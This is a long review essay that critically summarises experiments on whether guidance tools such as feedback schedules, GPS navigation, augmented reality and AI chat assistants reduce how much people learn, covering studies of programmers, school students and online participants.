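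Pooled experiments leave it unclear whether less frequent feedback improves learning. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of giving feedback less often, whether people were tested during practice, soon afterwards or after a delay. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, a related analysis of 1,145 participants, estimated the benefit of less feedback at 0.06 SD immediately after practice and 0.21 SD after a delay. The hypothesis predicts such an increase, but chance could easily produce one of that size. McKay and colleagues estimate that the original experiments were severely underpowered, with too few participants to detect the effect reliably. The hypothesis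 could still be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than its place in textbooks suggests.

Studies of medical training use tasks that are closer to ordinary procedures. Sattelmayer, Elsig and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, found four randomised trials that compared feedback during an action with feedback after it. The learners practised moving a patient's joint, placing part of an artificial hip, tying surgical knots or examining a colon, all in simulation. Soon after training, the two groups performed almost identically. Three of the trials tested people again between five days and six weeks later. In those tests, learners who had received feedback during the action did about 0.35 SD better, the opposite of what the guidance hypothesis predicts, although the difference was not statistically significant.

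Only the colon trial, with 30 medical students, measured transfer, and its result was different. On a changed task a week later, students who had received feedback after the examination did 0.94 SD better than those who had received it during the examination, though they had shown no such advantage when they repeated the original task. The trial was small, and Sattelmayer and colleagues rate all the trials as having a high risk of bias, partly because teachers and learners knew which method they were using. But it is another case in which a difference appeared only when the task changed.

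A device can also physically guide the hand. Williams, Tremblay and Carnahan (2016), in *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, had 27 adults trace a curve 100 times with a stylus attached to a small robotic arm. They were randomly split into three groups. When the stylus strayed, the arm pulled it back towards the curve for one group, pushed it further away for another, and did nothing for the third. A day later, everyone traced the curve without any forces. The group whose mistakes the arm had exaggerated was more accurate than the group whose mistakes it had corrected, although it had done worst during practice. It was not reliably better when speed was counted along with accuracy.

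The group that practised without forces fell between the other two and didn't differ reliably from either, so the experiment gives no clear sign that the helpful arm did harm compared with ordinary practice. It does suggest that people can learn a good deal from correcting their own errors, which a guide that prevents errors gives them little chance to do.

### Turn-by-turn directions

A route is also a procedure, because it is a series of turns. Satellite navigation gives the driver each turn when she needs it, much as Alexa gives a cook each step.

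In *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning*, ten people drove a route with a GPS display and eleven drove it with minimal spoken directions from the experimenter. Everyone then drove the route again without GPS. The GPS group chose correctly at 71% of the intersections, compared with 84% for the other group. The difference of 1.8 SD is very large, but the study was small. Both groups had help on their first drive, though the group that remembered more had less help and no screen to look at.

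*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* describes an earlier experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues, in which people walked six routes. One group used GPS, another used maps, and a third walked each route once with the experimenter before walking it alone. At the end of each route, the GPS group was worse than the third group at pointing back to the start and at drawing the route. The third group had an advantage in this comparison because it had already seen each route once.

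Navigation aids could weaken memory for a route in at least two ways. People may stop keeping track of where they are because the device does it for them, or the device may distract them from the street. Gardony and colleagues found evidence of distraction. Their aid gave people the distance and direction to the destination but left them to choose the turns, and they still remembered less of their surroundings. Some of the loss may therefore come from attending to the device.

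How much people learn also depends on the design of the aid. In *Rethinking GPS navigation*, people went on a scavenger hunt across Microsoft's campus. Some followed turn-by-turn directions, while others used Soundscape, an app that plays a sound from the direction of the destination and leaves the route to the user. Among people new to the campus, those who used Soundscape became significantly better at pointing to the places they had visited and at finding them on a map. The method made little difference among people who already knew the campus, because they had less left to learn.

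Navigation systems can also teach drivers more while still giving them directions. *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems* (Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss, 2017) compared standard instructions in a driving simulator with versions that told drivers more about landmarks at the turns. Drivers who heard the modified instructions learned more about their surroundings, although learning was not their task. Learning evidently depends on more than the amount of guidance, since these drivers heard more words at each turn than the others did.

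All of these experiments measured what people learned about a particular place. To study whether years of using GPS weaken the general ability to find one's way, researchers have mostly compared people who use it a lot with people who use it less. *Habitual use of GPS* is one such study. According to The Map Room's *GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory* (2022), among 50 drivers, those with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later and found a steeper decline in those who had used GPS more.

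The study's title states that GPS causes the harm, but the study's method can't establish that. People with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use GPS, and someone whose memory is declining may start to use it more. Following the same people over time reduces this problem a little, but 13 people are too few to rule out other explanations.

According to PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*, a broader review by Laura Miola and colleagues found that frequent GPS users knew their surroundings slightly less well and had a slightly poorer sense of direction, but these associations were very weak. The reviewers also say that people who navigate badly may use GPS more.

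GPS can greatly reduce how much people learn about one route even if lifetime GPS use is only weakly associated with poorer navigation ability. A driver who follows GPS to a new office may not learn the way there, but this doesn't mean she has lost the ability to learn routes. Not learning the way is a small case of never-skilling, and it matters only if she will someday need to make the trip without GPS. Losing the ability to learn routes would be deskilling, for which the navigation research provides only weak evidence.

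### Instructions laid over the work

Augmented reality (AR) adds instructions to the user's view of the task, for example by outlining the next screw to remove. With a paper manual, users have to match a diagram to the machine themselves, but AR does this for them. Duggan and Payne's video recorder experiments give some reason for concern about this, because lit buttons cancelled the benefit of reading several steps at once.

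In a randomised experiment reported in the 2015 paper *Evaluating virtual reality and augmented reality training for industrial maintenance and assembly tasks*, Nirit Gavish and colleagues had forty expert technicians learn to assemble an electronic actuator, a device that turns a signal into movement. Some trained with AR, while others practised on the real device with the help of a filmed demonstration. Training with AR took longer, but the technicians who used it left fewer errors uncorrected when they were later tested on the real task.

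So AR guidance doesn't necessarily teach less than a more traditional method. It's uncertain how far this applies to a beginner at home, because experienced technicians already know how such machines fit together and may learn from an outlined screw what a beginner would miss. The extra training time may also have helped. AR was compared only with film, so we don't know whether it does better or worse than paper, which leaves more of the matching to the reader. A test that follows training also can't show what technicians will remember months later, when they might face the same repair without the headset. Designers could make AR more demanding, for instance by prompting users to reflect on a step.

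### What an AI assistant adds

Like an AI assistant, these tools respond to the user's situation and do some of the noticing and deciding that a manual leaves to the reader. Most of them do less of it than an AI assistant can. The grey arrows in the ball puzzle ruled out illegal moves but left people to find the solution, while an assistant could list every move in order. A navigation system chooses every turn, but it only helps with journeys. One AI assistant can help with the journey, the salmon and the broken bicycle brake, so a person who relies on it may miss practice in many more tasks.

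Users also can't ask the older tools for reasons. Van Nimwegen and colleagues point out that users aren't told why a command is greyed out. A cook can ask an AI assistant why the spinach goes in last, and the answer will help her when she has only kale. It is therefore risky to assume that an assistant will affect learning in the same way as greyed-out commands or spoken directions.

However, people can have an explanation available and still not learn it. In the first ball experiment, the guided group opened the list of rules as often as the unguided group. Six of the 15 people in the guided group still didn't know the central rule at the end, perhaps because the arrows meant they never had to apply it themselves.

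## What happens to people's skill when an AI assistant is taken away?

In Van Nimwegen's puzzle studies, people practised with or without help, and then everyone worked alone. Since 2023, researchers have run the same kind of test with AI assistants. In most of these studies, they randomly chose who got the assistant, so the groups should have been alike at the start. If their unaided scores later differ, the most likely reason is how they practised.

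### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 people, most of them professional or freelance programmers. All wrote Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that have to do several things at once.

The programmers had 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran, and code that fetched records and handled any that were missing. The instructions briefly explained the ideas they needed, with examples, and everyone could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution to either task if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible.

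Right afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered the ideas behind Trio, what certain pieces of code would do, and where the bugs were. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 SD). If the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.

The assistant didn't reliably save time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. Although the AI group learned less, everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

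In an earlier trial run with 20 people, AI did save time, and the gap in quiz scores was much larger, at 1.7 standard deviations. But the recordings showed that several people without AI struggled with ordinary Python unrelated to Trio, such as formatting text. Shen and Tamkin added hints about this for the main study. In other trial runs, on one recruitment site, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. For the main study, the researchers switched to another site and checked screen recordings.

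The recordings also suggest that the AI group learned less because it ran into fewer errors. The typical programmer in that group ran into one error, compared with three for the typical programmer without AI. Some of those errors involve ideas that the quiz tested. In Trio, for example, a programmer who calls certain functions without "await" gets a warning, because the function never runs. To get rid of the warning, she has to find out what "await" does. The two groups differed most on the debugging questions, which fits this explanation, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison.

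The quiz didn't ask people to write code, because the researchers didn't want them to lose marks for small syntax errors. So it measured how well people understood Trio, not whether they could write the timer again on their own. A programmer with a poor score might still have been able to write it with the documentation open. People took the quiz right after the task, so it also can't show what either group would have remembered a week later.

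### Six ways of using an assistant

People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and described six patterns of use, which cover 24 of the 26 people.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | asked for the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | began with a question or two, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
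| Iterative debugging | had the AI check or fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Code with explanation | asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Code, then questions | got the code first, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These 24 people averaged 51%, which implies that the people without AI averaged about 66%. Programmers who asked only about concepts therefore did roughly as well as those with no assistant, while those who left the coding or debugging to the AI did far worse. Only complete delegation clearly saved time, taking three and a half minutes less than the 23 minutes people took without AI.

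*Delegating use* means asking an assistant for the finished answer or the next action. *Explanatory use* means asking it for reasons, concepts or hints while doing the work oneself. The table can't show whether delegators would have scored higher if they had been told to ask more questions, because the programmers chose their own patterns. Someone who asks how Trio handles errors may be more curious than someone who pastes in the answer, or may already know more about this kind of programming. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have been struggling from the beginning, which would explain why they were both the slowest and the lowest scoring. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

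Some people pasted the AI's code, while others typed it out by hand, which took longer. Their quiz scores were much the same, which counts against the idea that carrying out the steps is enough to learn them. People can copy code accurately while thinking about something else.

Several people in the AI group seemed to know they had missed something. One wrote that the assistant had made them lazy, and another wished they had paid more attention to Trio's syntax. On average, people in the AI group also rated their own learning lower than people in the other group rated theirs.

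### An assistant that gives answers and one that gives hints

To find out whether the kind of help matters, researchers have to assign it themselves. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The journal version was published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, such as combinatorics, and solved an example or two on the board. The students worked through practice problems and then took an exam with their books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

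The classes differed only in what the students could use while practising. Some had their books and notes. Others had a laptop with an open chatbot, much like ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 and had access to the problem they were working on. The remaining classes had a guarded tutor that ran on the same model. Its instructions contained the correct solution, common student mistakes and the teachers' advice on how to respond to them, along with a requirement to give hints one at a time and not give away the answer.

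The table shows average scores out of 100. The score for each of the two AI groups is the average of the group with books plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students with books, but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher than the book group during practice, but about the same on the exam. Comparing the three methods by practice scores alone would therefore have been misleading.

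This experiment and the one with programmers both report a loss of 17%, but the programmers' loss was larger. The Turkish students' loss is 17% of a low average score, or about 5 points out of 100 (0.2 SD). The programmers lost about 15 points out of 100 (0.74 SD). A loss of 0.2 SD after a single practice period is still worrying, but few teachers would notice it in one student.

The open chatbot could have done harm by giving wrong answers. When the researchers gave it each practice problem ten times and asked "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Students did worse in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong. If they had learned its mistakes, they would also have lost much more on the matching exam problems than on others, but they lost only a little more. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a crutch. The message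 students sent it most often was "What is the answer?"

Current assistants make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023. More accurate answers would raise the practice scores further, but they wouldn't help students who copy them learn. They would also give students less reason to check the answers.

The students also had a good reason to ask the assistant for answers and copy them, since both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

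It is encouraging that students used a powerful AI model, through the guarded tutor, with no measurable harm. But they learned no more than students with a textbook, despite more than doubling their practice scores. The tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, so it isn't certain which safeguard prevented the harm. The finding about wrong answers suggests it was the withholding.

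Unlike the programmers, these students didn't notice the problem. Those with the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better, though they hadn't. Both kinds of AI also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

### A procedure that people already know

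Most adults have learned to add, multiply and divide fractions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether briefly using an AI assistant affects how well people do this afterwards. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading.

In the first experiment, people worked through 12 increasingly hard fraction problems. Some worked alone, while others had a chat assistant that could already see the problem, so they could get the answer with a very short message. Everyone then got three more problems to solve without the assistant. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

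One of the three final problems, which had also appeared in the practice, was to add 2/3 and 1/4, then multiply the result by 3/5. To add the fractions, a person has to rewrite them as 8/12 and 3/12, which add up to 11/12. Multiplying the tops and the bottoms then gives 33/60, or 11/20. A person who had asked the assistant may have seen 11/20 a few minutes earlier without doing any of these steps.

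The AI group solved fewer of the final problems and skipped more of them. However, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone (26%) from the analysis, but only 6 of the 191 who had AI (3%).

Uneven exclusions could make an assistant look harmful even if it had no effect. Suppose that each group has 100 people, of whom 75 can solve every problem and 25 can't solve any, and that the assistant makes no difference. If the researchers drop all 25 weak people from the group that worked alone, its score rises to 100%. If they drop only three weak people from the AI group, its score is 77%, and the assistant would seem to have done serious damage. The real exclusions may not have been this lopsided in skill, but it is hard to be sure because the researchers didn't test people before the practice began.

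The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first tried three simple fraction problems without help, so the researchers could apply the same standard to both groups before anyone had used AI. They also gave the people without AI a panel of worked examples during practice. Everyone had already seen these examples, so the panel contained nothing new. The researchers removed it before the final problems, so both groups lost something from the screen.

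In the strictest analysis, Liu and colleagues kept only people who had solved all three opening problems. This removed fairly similar shares of both groups, 59% of the AI group and 54% of the group without AI. Among those who remained, the AI group solved 78% of the final problems, compared with 85% for the other group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. The AI group also skipped 7% of the problems, compared with 5%, but this difference could easily be chance.

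The gap of 7 percentage points is smaller than the one in the first experiment and is the safer estimate, but it applies only to people who were already good at simple fractions. People who had asked the AI directly for answers did worst, though again they had chosen to use it that way.

The third experiment used reading questions like those in American college admission tests. People read two short texts that disagreed, such as on whether libraries should drop late fees, and chose how one writer would reply to the other. Half of the 201 people recruited had GPT-5 for the first five questions, and everyone did the last three without it. Among the 168 people whose results the researchers kept, those who had used AI got 76% of the last three right, compared with 89% for the others, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Those who had used AI also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with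 1% for the others.

Answering a reading question isn't a procedure in the way that adding fractions is, so this result is weaker evidence about recipes and repairs. But it does suggest that the effect isn't limited to arithmetic.

Liu and colleagues take the skipping to mean that AI makes people less persistent. They suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. They also think that people who never work through a problem alone don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either. People may also have skipped because they were disappointed, since losing GPT-5 is a bigger disappointment than losing a panel of tips, and they lost nothing by skipping. The evidence on persistence is weaker than the evidence on scores, because the difference in skipping wasn't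 significant in the fractions experiment with the fairest comparison.

### Two and a half years of homework

These experiments lasted a single sitting or a few class periods, and the researchers chose the assistant. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied what happened when school students started using AI on their own. They obtained the records of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, covering 30 months up to June 2025. By then about 80% of the students had started using AI, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and they reported in a survey when they had begun.

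The researchers compared how each student's scores changed after the student started using AI with how scores changed over the same months among students who never used it. This method accounts for lasting differences between students, such as ability, and for events that affect everyone, such as a hard exam, but not for something else that happens to a particular student around the time she starts using AI.

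Students who adopted AI had almost the same scores beforehand as those who didn't. About six months after they adopted it, their homework scores were 18% higher, and their time on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to around 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. As in Turkey, students scored better while they had help and worse without it.

Homework times suggest that many AI users let the chatbot do the work. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, but 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months took less. These faster students got high marks for homework and low marks in exams. AI users who took between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. Their earlier exam scores had been close to average, so they were not simply the best students, but they may have had stricter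 parents or a better idea of how to learn from a chatbot.

Students who used AI more lost more in exams, from about 5% for those who reported up to an hour a week to about 30% for those who reported five hours or more. The losses were greatest in subjects such as politics and geography, at 27% on average, and smallest in Chinese, at 9%. Students who started with the highest scores lost more than those who started with the lowest.

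The direction of these results is believable, but their size is harder to accept. A 20% fall amounts to 1.4 standard deviations (SD). In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls this extraordinarily large for education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. The figure is so large partly because scores averaged over many subjects vary less between students than scores in a single subject, so the same fall equals more SDs. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 SD, which is still large.

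The effect is also large for the amount of work that students skipped. The researchers estimate that the time saved on homework was only 5 to 6% of students' total study time. Strömberg and colleagues point out that homework may teach more per hour than sitting in class, and that students who outsource it probably outsource other tasks as well. A student who hasn't practised last week's material may also follow this week's lesson less well.

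Demombynes suggests that some other trouble may have both led students to use AI and lowered their scores. In parts of China, for example, many parents move away for work, and their children's results tend to suffer. Strömberg and colleagues reply that hardly any students who weren't using AI had their scores fall this much over six months. That is a good reason to doubt that such troubles explain the whole effect, but they could explain some of it.

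The reported starting dates are another reason for caution. The researchers estimate that students who had been using AI for five months in early 2023 had lost about 25%, more than later users did. Those students must have reported starting in September or October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it isn't clear what they could have used then to do their homework so well. They may have misremembered the date, or something else may have been lowering their scores.

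### Missed practice and lost ability

When people who used an assistant score lower than people who didn't, the gap usually doesn't show that anyone lost skill.

Suppose two cooks each score 50 out of 100 on a salmon dish made from memory. One then makes it several times from a printed recipe, and the other makes it as often with an AI assistant. When both cook it from memory again, the first scores 60 and the second still scores 50. The second cook is 10 points behind because she missed the practice that helped the first, but she hasn't lost any skill. If her score had fallen to 45, she would have lost some. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher has to test her both before and after she uses the assistant.

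None of the programmers had used Trio before, so they had no skill with it to lose. The AI group learned less of it, which is never-skilling on a small scale. The students in Turkey had seen the topics before, but they hadn't taken a test on them just before the practice, so we can't tell from their scores whether anyone lost skill. The simplest explanation is that students with the open chatbot solved fewer problems themselves and so learned less from the practice.

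The result most likely to show a real loss of skill comes from the second fractions experiment, where people who had asked the AI for answers did worse on the final problems than they had on the opening ones. However, two of the three final problems required several operations, while each opening problem required only one, so the lower scores don't show that these people had become worse at fractions. The people without AI faced the same harder problems, but they were warmed up from just having done 11 problems by hand.

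A few minutes with a chatbot also seem unlikely to erase something people learned at school. It's more likely that they were out of practice or didn't feel like making an effort, and either could pass within the hour.

The Chinese results offer a better way to tell missed practice from lost ability, because the students took both monthly exams on recent lessons and entrance exams for high school and college that covered several years of work. The loss on the entrance exams built up slowly. It averaged about 7% across all users, and reached 24% for the high-school exam and 18% for the college exam only among students who had used AI for two years or more. This pattern fits missed practice better than lost ability. If AI had damaged what students already knew, even those who had started recently should have done much worse on the entrance exams, since most of that material was old.

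We would expect this if students kept most of what they had learned before they had AI, but learned less of what they were taught afterwards. This evidence is weaker than that from the monthly exams, because each student took an entrance exam only once or twice. Still, it is evidence against the idea that using AI quickly wipes out existing knowledge.

Someone who has missed practice can usually still get it. A programmer who pasted in her Trio code could write the timer herself the next day. But missed practice becomes serious when it goes on for years, or when later work depends on the missed skill, as algebra depends on fractions. Experienced professionals differ because they already have a skill to lose.

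### Later, by hand, and with a different task

In all the randomised experiments described here, people took the unaided test in the same sitting as the practice. The gap might grow by the following week if people remember better what they worked out themselves, or it might vanish, as it did with the macramé knots. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) did test more than 6,000 middle-school students a week later, but it compared AI help with other tutoring software, so its results don't show how students would have done with no help.

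Not all experiments find a loss. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, found no overall effect on an unaided exam among 572 students. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who had used AI scored higher, both immediately and a week later.

The tasks were all on a screen or on paper. The loss of skill could be smaller for physical procedures than for mathematics, because a cook who follows spoken steps still practises the actions, whereas a student who gets the answer to a fraction problem from a chatbot can skip the whole procedure. The loss could also stay hidden for longer, because the cook will feel that she made the dish herself.

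The studies did little to test transfer either. The Turkish exam problems closely resembled the practice problems, and one of the final fraction problems was an exact repeat. The Chinese entrance exams came closest to testing transfer, since a single mathematics problem may combine algebra and geometry without indicating which method to use. The results from Judd's underwater targets and the conference schedules suggest that easy guidance can do most of its harm when the task changes. If that holds for AI assistants, tests that closely resemble the practice will underestimate the loss. To find out, researchers could have people bake a cake with an assistant or from a printed recipe, then invite them back a month later to bake it alone in a taller tin.

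## Why do some experiments find that people learn more with AI?

The researchers who found learning losses in Turkey and among programmers let people use a chatbot freely and then took it away. Contractor and Reyes did the same with university students and found a gain. Several other experiments also found gains, so the effect of an assistant probably depends on some difference between the experiments.

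### Half an hour with ChatGPT

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States into computer labs to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Few of them knew much about their subject. They had up to 35 minutes to study it and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone got a short introductory text and could search the web. About half, chosen at random, could also use AI and had ChatGPT open on their screens. Nobody told these students how to use AI, and about 70% of them used it.

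Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without AI or notes. The students who had studied without AI got 56% right, up from 31% on a similar test before studying. Those who had been allowed AI scored about 7 points higher, or 0.28 SD. This average includes students who didn't use ChatGPT, and the researchers estimate a gain of 0.41 SD for those who did.

A week later the students returned for ten more questions and another essay, again without AI. Nobody had told them to expect a second test. The group that had not used AI earlier got 50% right, and the AI group was about 4 points ahead (0.21 SD). Chance alone would produce a lead that large about 7% of the time. Graders also rated the AI group's new essays 0.24 SD higher, with similar uncertainty.

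Contractor and Reyes's estimate of how much of the gain lasted has changed between versions of their paper. They put the lead after a week at 0.27 SD in both March and July 2026, and in July they calculated that about three quarters of the gain in percentage points had survived. Their October version puts that share at just over half. The students were essentially the same each time, so a change this large is a reason not to rely on any one of the figures.

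Cheating may have inflated the first result. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit using forbidden help on the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers found no cheating on the second test, so the smaller gain a week later is better evidence that students learned something.

Both groups worked for about 33 minutes. Students without AI spent 53% of that time writing, which includes taking notes and editing, and 44% reading and searching. Access to AI shifted about five percentage points, or only a minute and a half, from writing mostly to reading and searching. If students learned everything they knew from their 14 or 15 minutes of reading, an extra minute and a half at the same rate would add about 0.1 SD. ChatGPT's explanations probably account for more of the gain than the extra reading time.

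The weakest students in the experiment gained least. In the July analysis, Contractor and Reyes found a gain of about 0.05 SD on the first test for the quarter of students with the lowest college grades, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 SD for the other three quarters. Results were similar when students were grouped by their scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Each group had only about 40 to 50 students, so these differences are rough. Even the bottom quarter by SAT averaged a higher score than about three quarters of all test-takers, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who struggle at school.

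Students who were allowed AI judged its effect well. They guessed it had raised their score on the second test by about 4 points, while students who weren't allowed it guessed it would have added 25 points. But the Turkish students with the guarded tutor thought they had gained from it when they hadn't.

### What the students asked for

A research assistant read the conversations and grouped the students by how they had used ChatGPT. The table shows each group's lead over the students without AI, in standard deviations (SD).

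| Use of ChatGPT | Share of users | First test | First essay (with AI) | Essay a week later (without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | 61% | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Both | 27% | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Delegating | 9% | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who delegated to AI handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. On the second test, students who used AI for explanations scored 0.24 SD higher than students without AI, and students who used it both ways scored 0.28 SD higher. The delegating students scored lower than both of these groups.

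Students who had ChatGPT write some of their essay and also asked it for explanations learned about as much as those who only asked for explanations. They also spent about as long reading and searching, whereas those who only had it write spent about a third less time. Having the AI write some text may do little harm to someone who keeps studying the subject.

But the delegating row covers only about seven people. Sorting conversations also depends partly on judgement. In July, an AI model sorted them and put 32% of users in the delegating group and 8% in the mixed one. And like the programmers, the students chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start.

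### Learning from a finished letter

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing with AI learned more even though they did less of the work themselves. In this experiment, people practised writing cover letters for job applications, and some were randomly assigned to practise with an AI tool. On a writing test a day later, those who had used AI had improved more than those who had practised without it. Contractor and Reyes give the advantage as 0.41 SD. The AI group had also spent less time practising, typed less and reported less effort. Other people, whom the researchers asked to predict the outcome, had expected the tool to impair learning.

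In a further experiment, one group only saw an AI-written letter, which they couldn't edit. They did as well on the test as the people who had practised with the tool, and the people who had practised alone did worse again. So the benefit may have come from reading a good letter, and working with the AI may have added little or nothing. In a later version of the paper, *Coach not crutch*, Lira and colleagues also report that practice with the tool taught people more than either feedback from experienced human editors or searching Google for examples and tips.

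Suppose a woman applying to a bakery writes that she is hard-working and passionate about bread. The AI's version drops the adjectives, mentions that she ran a café's Saturday orders for two years, and explains why that would be useful to this bakery. By comparing the two, she can see what changed and make the same change in a letter to a hotel the next day. On her own, she might redraft the first letter five times without finding the problem, because she has never seen a better one. Lira and colleagues think it helps that the examples are personalised. Both letters are about her, so any difference between them is in the writing.

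Learning from a finished example resembles the worked-example effect in algebra, but readers can learn only what they can see in the example. Most of what makes a cover letter good is visible on the page. However, the answer 11/20 doesn't show the step of finding a common denominator, and a photograph of cooked salmon doesn't show that the spinach went in last.

Seeing the complete answer isn't enough to learn from it either. The programmers who pasted in the AI's code could see all of it and still did badly on the quiz. Meyer, who has tested whether AI feedback improves students' writing, told The Hechinger Report that she would expect a model essay to help if students put time and mental effort into it and think about it critically. The letter writers put in less effort overall, but they may have spent more of it noticing what makes a letter good.

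The test came only a day later and was on the same kind of writing. A cover letter also has no fixed sequence of steps to forget, so the finding applies best to the parts of a procedure where people need to know what a good result looks like, such as how brown the onions should be.

### Fourteen other experiments

Contractor and Reyes also combined 24 estimates from 14 other randomised experiments in which students took the tests without AI. On average, students who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29) than those who hadn't, so the average student who had used AI would do better than about 58% of those who hadn't.

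The interval describes the average across experiments. Individual results vary far more, as this selection from the July version shows.

| What students learned | Help with AI | Comparison group | Effect on unaided test (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Turkey | open chatbot | books and notes | −0.19 |
| Programming in Java, Germany | ChatGPT | no AI | −0.01 |
| Construction engineering | assistant, no guidance on using it | lecture slides | 0.09 |
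| Construction engineering | assistant with a framework for asking questions | lecture slides | 0.86 |
| Economics, Germany | AI tutor after ten minutes of reading | textbook | 0.13 |
| Economics, Germany | AI tutor throughout | textbook | 0.34 |
| School mathematics, Sierra Leone | guided AI in half the lessons | ordinary lessons | 0.26 |
| Dental procedures, China | training videos and ChatGPT | the same videos | 0.67 |

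An average over such different kinds of help can't predict how a particular assistant will affect learning, but it is evidence against the view that AI help usually harms learning.

The rules for choosing experiments may have made the average more favourable to AI. In the July version, Contractor and Reyes included only experiments on students, which left out two of the clearest losses, among Shen and Tamkin's programmers and Liu and colleagues' online participants. But the list also omits the cover-letter experiment, which found a gain, so the selection doesn't favour only one side.

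Journals may also be more likely to publish gains than failures. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of mathematics education in which Strohmaier and colleagues found an average gain of 0.42 SD but warned of substantial publication bias. It also cites a review in which Liang and colleagues found that only 21% of 56 studies had enough participants to meet minimum standards. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so those that are published tend to overestimate the effect.

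Few experiments in this research test people after a long delay, but one by Barcaui did. According to Fan, Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

### Does it depend on how people use the assistant?

The most popular explanation for the conflicting results is that people learn when they ask AI for explanations but not when they ask for answers. Contractor and Reyes set this out in a simple model in which a student divides her effort between reading and writing, both of which add to her knowledge. If she uses AI as a tutor, each minute of reading teaches her more, so she has reason to read more. If she has AI write the essay, neither her own writing nor what she learns from reading improves what she hands in, so she puts less effort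 into both. Whether a class learns more or less on average depends on which effect is larger.

Some of the evidence for this comes from randomized experiments. In the construction-engineering experiment, students given the assistant and a framework for asking questions learned far more than students given only the assistant. In the experiment in Turkey, the open chatbot reduced learning, while the guarded tutor neither reduced nor improved it.

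However, Fan points out that researchers in such experiments assign the kind of help people get, not how they use it. One student can click through hints without thinking, while another carefully checks a ready-made answer. Random assignment therefore supports the claim that the design of the help matters. The evidence for the narrower claim that asking for explanations makes people learn still comes from people who chose to ask for them.

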